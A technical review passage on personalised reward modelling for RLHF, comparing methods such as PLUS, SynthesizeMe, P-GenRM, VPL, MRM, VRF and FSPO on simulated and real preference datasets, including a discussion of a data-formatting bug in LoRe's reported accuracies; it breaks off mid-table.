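*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), which trains a language model to write the summaries. According to the project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, the summariser and the reward model are each trained using the other's output. The summariser writes a text $z$ about the user, and the reward model learns to predict the user's choices from scores of the form $r(x,y \mid z)$. The summariser is trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's predictions as the training signal. This should favour details that help predict choices over details that merely sound descriptive.

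Asked to summarise a conversation about Portugal, a language model may write that the user is interested in travel, without mentioning whether they like long answers. Joint training solves this problem by rewarding the summariser for including details that improve prediction, such as preferred length. But it rewards those details whether or not they are true. If people who ask about Portugal happen to like long answers, a summary could predict well by attributing that taste to this user, even if they don't have it.

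Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, needs no training of the judging model. It has three steps:

1. A language model sees one of the user's past pairs without the label. It writes an explanation of which answer the user might prefer and then makes a prediction. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some held-back choices.
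2. The model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. An automatic optimiser has previously improved the prompt for this step by trying it on other users.
3. With the persona in its input, the model goes through the past pairs again, and the method picks the most helpful ones as examples. The final prompt contains the persona and these examples.

A user may have picked an answer for its content or for its tone, and the choice alone doesn't show which. The filter in the first step is meant to deal with this, but a correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The held-back choices are a further check, but most users have few to spare. With three held-back choices, a set of explanations no better than guessing would predict all three correctly one time in eight. If ten such sets were tested and their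 guesses were independent, at least one would get all three right 74% of the time.

Ryan and colleagues compared the personas with the one- or two-sentence statements PRISM's participants had written about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a persona and a statement were a strong match. Of the personas from the 70-billion-parameter model, 56% matched the statement of the person they described. But a persona matched the statement of a randomly chosen participant 46–47% of the time. The personas therefore contain some personal information, but much of their content would fit almost anyone. When the researchers grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the largest groups were analytical depth, with 93 personas, and structured information, with 82, while humour had eight.

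Prediction accuracy shows the same loss of detail. With the 70-billion-parameter judge, a persona without example pairs lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 on PRISM, compared with giving the judge no information about the user. Example pairs alone raised it by 5.3 and 3.4 points, and adding the persona brought no further improvement. The margin of error is about four points on Chatbot Arena and just over one on PRISM. Notes modelled on ChatGPT's memory feature, with one to five insights from each interaction, hardly changed this judge's accuracy on either dataset.

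Personas helped more with the 8-billion-parameter judge on Chatbot Arena, where a persona alone added 3.7 points. Personas written with a prompt that the researchers had optimised using the larger model added 5.5 points alone and 7.9 with example pairs. This again suggests that compressing a user's history can help weaker models, though the 3-billion-parameter judge gained at most 0.5 points on the same data. More history also helped the 70-billion-parameter judge, whose accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional pair, from two pairs to 15.

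A summary written in advance also can't be tailored to the next prompt. For the user who wants short answers about code and long ones about history, "prefers concise answers" may describe most choices, but it is wrong for history. P-GenRM, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, avoids this by generating a new description for every prompt.

P-GenRM is a generative reward model, meaning it writes its evaluation as text and the system reads the scores from that text. Given a prompt and a random selection of the user's past pairs, it first describes what the user probably wants in this situation. It then writes weighted criteria and scores each candidate answer against them.

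Its training starts with examples written by OpenAI's o3 model, filtered to remove bad ones. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of

$$R = 0.5\,PR + 1.0\,OR.$$

The outcome reward $OR$ is 1 if the chosen answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. Another language model sets the process reward $PR$, between 0 and 1, by judging how well the evaluation covers the user's stated preferences, or synthetic ones if the user stated none. A correct prediction gets a total reward of 1.0 even if its criteria are irrelevant, while a wrong prediction based on the right criteria gets at most 0.5. In the last stage, the model trains on an increasing share of difficult pairs, using only the outcome reward.

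Even without this training, asking a judge to write the description and criteria first did better than giving it only the past pairs, by 2.1 to 6.9 points across two model sizes and both datasets. The gain presumably comes from making the model state what the labels imply before it scores the new answers. It can't come from having less to read, because the history stays in the judge's input while it writes. The same technique raised o3's accuracy by 4.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.5 on PRISM compared with o3 without user information, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues didn't test o3 with the raw history alone.

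To reduce noise, P-GenRM can write several evaluations for the same prompt. It can also borrow from other users, whom it has sorted into 50 groups by their inferred preferences. With $m$ evaluations based on the user's own history and $n$ based on the histories of similar users, the final score is

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}.$$

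The two averages count equally, so with 16 of the user's own evaluations and eight from similar users, each similar user's evaluation counts twice as much as one of the user's own. This was the best setting in the tests. Raising the number of similar users from eight to 16 lowered accuracy by more than three points on both datasets. Since this doesn't change the total weight of similar users' evaluations, the loss probably came from including people whose tastes were less like the user's.

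P-GenRM loses the main computational advantage of a summary because it has to read past pairs and write an evaluation for each new prompt, and its best setting does this 24 times. A developer who only wants a better description of the user could also ask the user for one. On a sample of PRISM, o3 correctly predicted 62.4% of choices without user information, 64.0% after inferring a persona, and 64.2% when given the participant's own statement of the style they wanted. Combining the persona and the statement with the participant's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity raised accuracy to 66.2%. People's stated preferences and the personas a model infers from their choices seem to contain partly different information.

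### Learned user vectors

The history can be compressed further into a vector, a list of numbers that only a trained network can use. A separate network, the encoder, computes the vector from the user's labelled pairs, and the reward model takes it as an extra input. A 512-entry vector takes up about one kilobyte per user.

Group Preference Optimization (GPO) keeps more of the history than this. It turns past answers into embeddings, vectors that represent their content, and trains a small transformer to predict preferences from these embeddings and their labels. Forty pairs then become 80 vectors instead of 26,000 tokens. The developer built the embeddings without reference to any user, and the transformer can't use information they leave out. For example, if an embedding mainly represents an answer's topic, the transformer will have trouble detecting a preference for a particular tone.

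Variational Preference Learning (VPL) compresses all of the user's pairs into one vector. Its encoder outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid H)$ over possible user vectors $z$, so that a short history can lead to an uncertain estimate. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid H)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid H)\,\big\|\,N(0,I)\big),$$

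summed over the user's pairs in the first term. The first term rewards vectors that help to predict the user's choices. The second is a penalty for moving away from a standard normal distribution, which is the same for everyone.

The penalty limits how much the vector can reveal about a user. Suppose two equally common types of user always make opposite choices. Without the type as an input, the reward model's average loss is at least $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per choice. With it, the loss can fall to zero. But a vector that reliably identifies the type incurs a penalty of at least 0.69 on average. With $\beta = 1$ and one choice to predict per vector, the penalty cancels the entire benefit. The encoder can then do just as well by giving everyone the same distribution, and the reward model becomes a pooled one again. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Predicting many choices from each vector,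 or using a smaller $\beta$, makes it less likely.

Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), a 2026 method, also represents each user by a learned vector. Its name refers to swapping the chosen and rejected answers, which turns a user's history into that of an imaginary user with the opposite tastes while keeping the text the same. An encoder that gives both histories the same vector must be ignoring the labels. Training the encoder to separate the two vectors would therefore penalise the kind of shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in their small models.

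Wang and colleagues argue that a single vector can lose fine details of a user's preferences, and that language models trained mainly on text may have trouble using such vectors. A written summary can record that someone wants short answers about code and long ones about history, in words the reward model can already interpret. With a vector, the encoder and reward model have to learn how to represent and interpret such preferences from the users in the training data. The resulting representation is specific to those two networks, so replacing the backbone usually means retraining the encoder and recomputing every user's vector. Users also have no practical way to notice or correct errors in their vectors.

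## Tests on simulated users and on real people

A fair comparison of these methods requires the same users, labelled pairs and backbone for each, as in Wang and colleagues' tests on simulated users. Each method saw four of a user's labelled pairs and then predicted that user's choice on a new pair. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the 500-million-parameter Qwen model as the backbone.

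| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| GPO | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| SPL | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| History in context | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

On UF-P-2, P-TTT adds 25.5 points to the pooled model's accuracy and MRM adds 19.7, while no other method adds more than 3.5. VPL stays at about 50%, as it would if its encoder had collapsed and were giving every user the same vector. With the larger Llama-3.2-1B, P-TTT scores 74.5% on UF-P-2 and MRM scores 70.7%. MRM is less reliable on UF-P-4, where it beats putting the user's history in context when the backbone is Llama but not when it is Qwen.

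### How the simulated users choose

Both UF-P datasets come from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. In UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the answer rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always prefers the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds a type that judges by instruction following and another that judges by truthfulness.

Adapting to a user of UF-P-2 only requires finding out which of two types the user belongs to. Because these users never make mistakes, one label is enough to identify the type if the two types disagree about the pair. The test users belong to the same types as the training users, and the training data contain about 3,800 examples of each type. A model can therefore learn both scoring functions in advance and use the four pairs only to choose between them.

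This suits MRM, which uses two base reward functions by default, and may explain why its lead shrinks when there are four types. P-TTT also benefits, because its shared parameters are trained on the same types that appear in the test. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a method learns unfamiliar preferences.

PersonalLLM has more varied users, each a different weighted mixture of ten reward models. Wang and colleagues trained on 100 such users, then tested on those 100 and on 20 new ones. Reward factorisation assumes that users are such mixtures, so ten suitable base functions could reproduce every user perfectly. P-TTT should also do well on PersonalLLM, because its update is close to factorisation.

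Lee, Kweon and colleagues got very different results on PersonalLLM when they tested VRF, their factorisation method that represents users as distributions, although their backbone, the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, was about the same size. They also tested the methods on two datasets of real people's choices. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of learned prototypes.

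| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

The pooled model scores 90.4% on simulated users whom the researchers label "very diverse", compared with 48.8% in the test by Wang and colleagues. The scores presumably differ because most pairs in the first test have one answer that nearly all the users prefer, while the pairs in Wang and colleagues' test divide the users about evenly. Model size can't explain such a large gap.

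Personalisation doesn't always help, even on simulated users. The pooled model, which isn't personalised, scores 90.4%. VRF makes about half as many errors, but the other methods in the table do worse than the pooled model. PReF, the factorisation method that starts from an SVD, scored 94.4% on users from its training data but only 81.1% on new ones.

The share of contested pairs matters a great deal. Suppose a share $c$ of the pairs divides users evenly, so that the pooled model gets half of those right, and a personalised model gets a share $p$ of them right. If the two models do equally well on all other pairs, personalisation adds

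$$c\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

to the accuracy. The pooled model's accuracy of about 50% on UF-P-2 suggests that $c$ is near 1 there, in which case P-TTT gets about 75% of contested pairs right. If only one pair in ten were contested, the same skill would add 2.6 points instead of 25.5. Real people compare many answers of which one is simply better, so researchers should expect smaller gains from them even if a method works equally well.

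### PRISM and Reddit summaries

Cai and colleagues compared MRM with seven other approaches on two datasets, PRISM and Reddit TL;DR. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models about value-laden topics and judged the replies. In the Reddit dataset, annotators chose between two summaries of a post. The researchers randomly split the users into two halves, trained the models on one half, and adapted them to the other half as new users. They set aside half of each person's data for testing and repeated the experiment with 20 different splits.

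PRISM has only about six conversations per person, while the 40 Reddit annotators labelled thousands of pairs each on average. To simulate scarce feedback with the Reddit data, Cai and colleagues trained on 100 or 150 pairs from each known annotator and used 50 pairs to adapt to each new one. The table shows per-user accuracy in percent, averaged over known and new users together.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs | Reddit, 150 pairs |
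|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward without further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Pooled model | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe, prompted | 63.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| MRM with a newer backbone | 65.3 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

Only MRM beats the pooled model on PRISM, by 0.5 points. On Reddit it leads by 1.0 and 1.2 points, and LoRe and GPO are also slightly ahead of the pooled model. Cai and colleagues report an improvement of around 1.5% over the best competing method, but this figure is relative and comes from the version of MRM with the newer backbone, Skywork-Reward-V2. Without any training, that backbone scores 0.8 points higher than the old one on PRISM and 1.8 points higher on Reddit. The table has no pooled model on the newer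 backbone, so it's unclear how much of that version's lead comes from MRM.

Most of the improvement over the original Skywork model comes from training on everyone's pooled choices, not from adapting to individuals. This training raises accuracy on PRISM by 4.9 points, roughly ten times what MRM then adds. MRM's gain may also be only partly due to personalization. Accuracy fell only slightly when Cai and colleagues reduced MRM to a single base function, which gives all users with a positive weight the same ranking.

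Some evidence suggests that a user's labels carry information specific to that user. In tests by Cai and colleagues, every method became more accurate on new users when given more of each user's labels. However, MRM did no worse on new Reddit annotators with 50 pairs each (69.0%) than on known annotators with 100 (68.7%).

Lee, Kweon and colleagues found a larger gain on PRISM, where VRF scored 1.7 points higher than their pooled model. But VRF's 61.8% is below the 64.4% that Cai and colleagues got from a pooled model on an 8-billion-parameter backbone. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different splits, but a developer might gain more from a better shared model than from personalising a weak one.

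VRF's lead over PAL on new PRISM users was largest, at 1.9 points, when each method had just one labelled pair from the user. This pattern fits a better shared starting point, because an advantage that came mainly from learning about individuals should grow with more pairs. Lee, Kweon and colleagues also credit the shared starting point, saying that users with little data can draw on what the model learned from others.

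VRF improves the predicted probabilities more clearly than the rankings. On PRISM, the pooled model's average logistic loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. VRF lowered the loss to 0.635 and reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Shrinking the pooled model's scores might achieve some of this improvement without any information about the user.

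### The users with the lowest accuracy

A method could greatly help people with unusual tastes but leave the average almost unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore also report accuracy for the users each model predicts worst. MRM's accuracy on new PRISM users was 37.9% for the worst 10%, 43.9% for the worst 20% and 53.2% for the worst half. The first two figures are below chance, which might suggest that MRM learned the opposite of these people's tastes.

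But the researchers choose the worst users by looking at the test results, so the group includes many whose scores were low by chance. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, and each user has 15 independent test pairs, the median in another version of the PRISM data. By chance alone, the worst 10% would average about 43%, the worst 20% about 48%, and the worst half about 55%. These figures are only two to five points above the measured ones. Users with fewer test pairs and related pairs from the same conversation would widen the spread further.

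Removing MRM's meta-learned starting point lowered accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% of new users from 37.9% to 36.1%, about the same drop as for new users overall (64.9% to 63.1%). Removing the extra emphasis on badly predicted users lowered accuracy for the worst 10% by only 0.7 points. MRM therefore seems to improve accuracy a little for everyone, with little sign that it especially helps the users it predicts worst.

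The Reddit data allow a better test because each annotator has nearly 1,900 test pairs, so chance affects the results far less. MRM also did better than the other methods on these data, but the worst 10% of the 40 annotators is only four people.

### Taking the personal part out of the model

Comparing a personalised model with a separately trained pooled one can mislead, because the two may differ in other ways. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this with Reward Basis Decomposition, a factorised model that splits each user's weights into two parts:

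$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u.$$

All users share $\bar{w}$, and $\delta_u$ is each user's deviation from it. The test was to set every $\delta_u$ to zero after training and measure how much accuracy changed. It used frozen vectors from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and allowed negative weights.

Their main test used Community Alignment, a dataset from the five-country study by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. They picked 200 people who each had at least 50 usable pairs in English. The median person had 225 pairs, far more than in PRISM.

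The full model was about 3.0 points more accurate than the original Skywork model, and this gain came entirely from the shared part. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points, with a spread of 0.19 points between runs. (The paper's wording leaves it unclear which version was ahead.)

The chosen settings penalise personal terms heavily, and each person's fitted scoring function ended up almost identical to the shared one. This alone could explain the result, so the test without any penalty is more informative. In that test, the difference was still only 0.12 points, with a spread of 0.24. Restricting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, produced no gain either.

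Next, Eldagla and colleagues trained the model on 140 people and adapted it to the other 60, keeping the base functions and $\bar{w}$ fixed. The shared weights alone scored 66.6% on these new users, 2.9 points more than the original Skywork model. The table shows the results of also fitting a personal term, with the spread over three runs.

| Labelled pairs from the new user | Accuracy with a personal term | Change from the shared weights | Spread |
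|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 points | 1.3 |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 points | 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 points | 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 points | 0.3 |

With five pairs, the loss is no larger than the spread, so this result alone doesn't show that adaptation does harm, but all four changes are negative. Eldagla and colleagues say that the difference disappears as the number of pairs grows, though the loss is slightly larger at 50 pairs than at 25.

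### Planted preferences

A method that finds no personal preferences may have missed them. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 synthetic users who liked some features and disliked others. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two of these users wanted opposite answers. A single scoring function for everyone got 52.2% right, while each user's own function got 91.1%.

They also compared each user's fitted function with that of another user chosen at random. On the synthetic data, the user's own function was 40 points more accurate on average. On PRISM and Community Alignment, it was no more accurate than the other user's.

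In a second control, the researchers used PRISM's own vectors and planted opposite preferences in two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so that many pairs are enough to find some personal preferences.

However, the planted signal was strong. Even the weakest version was half as long as the typical difference between two answers' vectors. If those differences pointed equally in all directions of the 4,096-dimensional space, their typical component along any one direction would be only about 1/64 of their length, and the planted signal would be about 30 times larger. Real answer vectors favour some directions, so this figure overstates the contrast, but the experiment doesn't show how weak a preference the method could still detect. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed weaker or differently encoded preferences.

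Both controls also assume that the backbone's vectors contain the relevant features. In one, the researchers put the preference directly into PRISM's vectors, and in the other, they computed the synthetic users' choices from the vectors. If a real person likes a kind of humour that the Skywork model barely represents, success with planted preferences would not reveal the problem.

### The error in LoRe's published accuracies

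Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the high accuracies reported in the LoRe paper. They found that the preprocessing in the released code stored the chosen answer as plain text but the rejected answer as a Python list, which put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected answer. The reward model could therefore identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone, in both the training and test data.

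Once both answers had the same format, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's creators confirmed in private correspondence that this bug had affected the published numbers. The code had a second error. It was meant to keep the base functions close to the original reward model's scoring layer, but it loaded a column of an unrelated internal matrix instead.

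A score of 98% should have looked suspicious anyway, because the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied that no model could score above about 80%. That study was small and used different prompts, but PRISM's participants would have to be remarkably consistent for a model to reach 98%.

The bug doesn't seem to affect the later comparisons. Cai and colleagues measured 63.0% for LoRe on PRISM, and Lee, Kweon and colleagues measured 60.0%, both close to the corrected figure. The bug also doesn't show that factorisation is a bad idea. On Community Alignment, LoRe clearly overfitted, fitting 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of the test pairs. Reward Basis Decomposition has the same basic form but penalises large weights, and it scored 72.5% on the training pairs and 67% on the test pairs.

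### A benchmark of personal criteria

Another way to study personalisation is to write answers that differ in how well they meet a particular person's needs. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. The questions come from LaMP-QA, which links each one to the asker's earlier questions and to a list of about five things that a good answer for this person should cover.

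For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list of personal criteria and one that avoided it. Human annotators then rated both on a scale from 1 to 5. For meeting the criteria, the answers that followed the list averaged at least 4.8 and the others about 1.5. Every question comes from a different person, and the benchmark includes none of that person's earlier choices, so it can't test whether a model learns from a user's labelled pairs.

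In the main test, the models were given no information about the user. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72.4% and 75.9% in the three subject areas. When Ma and colleagues gave it the list of criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. Finding out the criteria is evidently harder than judging an answer against them.

A model can score 75% on personal preferences without knowing anything about the person. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal criteria overlap with common sense. For example, someone with a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would consider good advice. The annotators also rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, so the two answers differ in more than how personal they are.

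Style also partly predicts which answer was chosen. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" identified it 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues regard this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, and reward models kept nearly the same accuracy after another model paraphrased the answers. But several dedicated reward models scored between 60% and 70%, not far above the classifier.

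When Ma and colleagues gave general reward models the ten most relevant of a user's earlier questions, with their descriptions, accuracy fell, perhaps because the models had not been trained on such input. When a separate model trained for the task first turned the user's history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level reached without user information.

They also trained five kinds of reward model on choices from Chatbot Arena, with and without a short written profile of each user. The table gives the plain average over the three subject areas, in percent.

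| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| GPO | 64.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
| PAL | 58.6 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 59.9 |

Profiles helped most methods on the 8-billion-parameter backbone but hurt three of the five on the smaller one. The best model overall was a plain Bradley–Terry model on the smaller backbone without a profile. However, according to the appendix, the Bradley–Terry and SynthesizeMe models in the "no profile" columns still received some user context, so for them the table measures only the effect of adding a written summary.

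Personalisation may not be able to close the 20-point gap between the best model and perfect knowledge of the criteria. Someone's earlier questions may show that they care about their career, but can't always show what they need from the next answer. A system could often find out more by asking them.

### Why real people gain so little

A shortage of labels is the simplest explanation, and it fits PRISM well. Half of a participant's six conversations go into the test set, so the adaptation set covers about three topics, however many pairs those conversations contain. The explanation fits Community Alignment less well, because even people with over 250 pairs gained nothing. Choosing one answer out of four produces three pairs, so 250 pairs may represent only a little over 80 decisions, but that is still far more than most users would make just to personalise an assistant.

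Inconsistent choices limit the accuracy of any model, but they wouldn't hide a broad taste. If a user prefers short answers and chooses accordingly 80% of the time, the majority of 15 relevant choices will reflect that taste more than 99% of the time. A taste that is relevant to only one pair in ten is harder to detect. One user in five would have no relevant pair among 15, and most of the others would have only one or two. Noise and a shortage of labels therefore do much more damage together than either does alone.

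PRISM's value-laden prompts could increase or reduce the gains from personalisation. People disagree about such topics, which should leave more for personalisation to learn. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form their opinions on contested questions only when asked, and a model can't learn a preference that doesn't last. MRM gained about twice as much on the Reddit summaries, which are less contentious, as on PRISM. However, the Reddit annotators also supplied more labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the number of labels.

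The backbone's vectors may also leave out the features on which people differ, since the original model was trained on pooled judgements. Barreto and colleagues suspected this when refitting a pooled model's last layer didn't help. But gains on PRISM are also small for methods that don't depend on frozen vectors. VRF fine-tunes its whole reward model and gains 1.7 points. The fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe, which takes a written persona and past choices as input, only matches the pooled model. Better vectors might help, but other factors probably limit the gains too.

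People may also differ less than the simulated users do, at least in choosing between the answers in these datasets. Suppose that one pair of answers in ten divides people into two equal groups, that each person follows their group's preference 80% of the time, and that a model assigns 75% of people to the right group. The model would correctly predict 65% of choices on those pairs, compared with 50% for a pooled model, and so gain 1.5 points overall. The gains on PRISM and Reddit are roughly this size. The results are therefore compatible with people having lasting differences that matter to them but affect few of the pairs in a typical dataset.

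Some experiments on real people have found larger gains. In Ryan and colleagues' test on PRISM, a user's example pairs added 3.4 points for a 70-billion-parameter judge. But that judge had not been trained on other users' choices, so the examples could have taught it what people in the dataset generally like. Training on pooled choices also teaches this, and it added 4.9 points on PRISM in Cai and colleagues' comparison. Giving the judge another user's example pairs would show how much of the gain came from the user's own preferences.

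HyRe needs the same check. Its tests treat whole datasets, synthetic personas and reading levels as users, and none of the comparisons in this section includes it. It can use labels from people who weren't in its training data, so PRISM would be convenient for testing it. A researcher could fit a set of weights to each participant's earlier choices, then test whether they predict that participant's later choices better than equal weights do, and better than weights fitted to another participant. The second comparison matters because a gain over equal weights might only mean that some heads suit PRISM as a whole better than others.

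## From a better score to better answers

An adapted reward model only ranks answers. To change what a user reads, a developer has to combine it with the language model that writes the answers.

### Using the score to produce an answer

In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the adapted reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The method needs only finished text, so it works even with a model that the developer can't modify. Writing 16 answers takes about 16 times as much computation as writing one, although a server can write them in parallel. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) reject best-of-N for personalised text because of the delay, in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. That seems too strong for short answers, though the extra computation is a real drawback.

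Reward-guided decoding writes a single answer and uses the reward model at every token. At each step, the system takes the language model's most likely next tokens and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(x, y_{<t}, v),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model's probability, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $r_u$ is the user's reward and $\lambda$ sets its influence. If the model gives one token a probability of 50% and another 25%, their logarithms differ by 0.69. With $\lambda = 1$, the reward must favour the less likely token by more than 0.69 to change the choice. The reward model therefore has to score unfinished answers, although it usually learned from complete ones.

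A developer can also train the answering model itself. Reinforcement learning for one user would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This requires a training run and a stored adapter for every user. Rezk and colleagues consider it infeasible for large numbers of users, since it takes orders of magnitude more computation than the other two approaches. Data are also a problem. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reward model on one user's choices alone, it needed over 500 comparisons to reach its full performance.

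Training a single answering model for all users avoids this. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts several of a user's labelled pairs in the model's input, then trains it to favour the answer that the same user would choose for a new prompt. A new user only has to label a few pairs. The method has no separate reward model. Its reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the scaled change in an answer's log-probability since the start of this training.

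### HyRe's summarisation test

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe with best-of-N on OpenAI's Summarize from Feedback dataset, in which people rated several model-written summaries of the same text. The table gives the share of comparisons won by each method's chosen summary.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Ensemble, equal weights | 61.4% |
| HyRe, 1 labelled example | 60.0% |
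| HyRe, 2 examples | 61.7% |
| HyRe, 4 examples | 62.4% |
| HyRe, 8 examples | 63.1% |
| HyRe, 16 examples | 63.5% |

The ensemble accounts for 11.4 points of the 13.5-point gain over random choice, and sixteen examples add the other 2.1. One example makes the result slightly worse, as it did on RewardBench with the 2-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues report statistically significant results over more than 4,000 comparisons, so the improvement with more examples is probably real.

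The test shows that reweighting can improve the choice between summaries, which is stronger evidence than accuracy alone. But it treats the dataset as a single target, so it measures adaptation to what the raters generally liked. It also doesn't include the original reward model for comparison, which had outperformed the equally weighted ensemble on RewardBench at 2 billion parameters.

### Two studies with human participants

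Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, their factorised reward model, on 28 volunteers (an appendix shows results for 25). The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each person compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF estimated the person's weights from the first 15 choices, and the other 15 tested the result.

In the test, participants chose between a paragraph by GPT-4o and a personalised version of it. To produce the personalised version, the researchers had the model rewrite the paragraph under randomly chosen traits, such as "concise" and "formal", then picked the version with the highest personal score. This is best-of-N with deliberately varied candidates. Participants preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

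Some participants chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others had almost no preference. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their seven attributes, learned from simulated users, may not have included what the second group cared about. If the width of the interval reflects variation between participants, their individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 25 points. That is roughly twice what chance would produce with 15 comparisons each, which also suggests real differences between people.

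However, the 67% combines the effects of personalisation and rewriting. A group of young scientists may also share tastes, such as a preference for concise answers, and a model of their average taste could exploit those without any information about the individual. Comparing each person's chosen version with the version chosen for another participant would separate these effects.

PReF also showed a larger gain with simulated users than in the human study, though the setups differ too much for a direct comparison. Language models played the participants of PRISM, and the system used a form of guided generation. Its answers won 76.7% of comparisons with unpersonalised ones after five choices and 80.2% after ten. When the answering model was instead given the instructions that the real participants had written for it, its answers won only 61.9%.

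Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and balanced the group by gender and continent. Each person labelled nine pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. The model was a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on the preferences of 1,500 simulated people. Participants preferred its answers 68.2% of the time over the original Llama's and 72.3% of the time over those of a second baseline, which had learned to imitate the varied answers in the training data.

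The researchers asked the original model for answers in plain paragraphs of about 250 words in total, the average length of FSPO's answers, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two answers. This makes it less likely that people just chose the longer or better-formatted answer, but it also excludes from the test preferences about length and format that a real assistant could learn.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation either. In the tests with simulated people, a model with ordinary preference training and no information about the user won 72.4% of comparisons with the original Llama, while FSPO won 82.6%. About two-thirds of the gain over 50% therefore came from preference training that was the same for everyone. The human study had no such baseline and didn't test whether another participant's nine choices would have worked as well.

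Singh and colleagues also report that FSPO predicted 82.8% of held-out choices in PRISM, but no method exceeded 65.3% on that dataset in tests by Cai and colleagues. The gap is large enough to justify checking whether the example pairs overlap with the test pairs.

### Why accuracy may not carry over

Rezk and colleagues studied how reward scores affect answers by adapting several kinds of reward model to new users and using them to guide decoding. They measured both pairwise accuracy and policy accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher decoding score. The decoding score combines the language model's score with the reward. The first table covers Reddit summaries for 31 new users with simple style preferences, using a 1.7-billion-parameter answering model.

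| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
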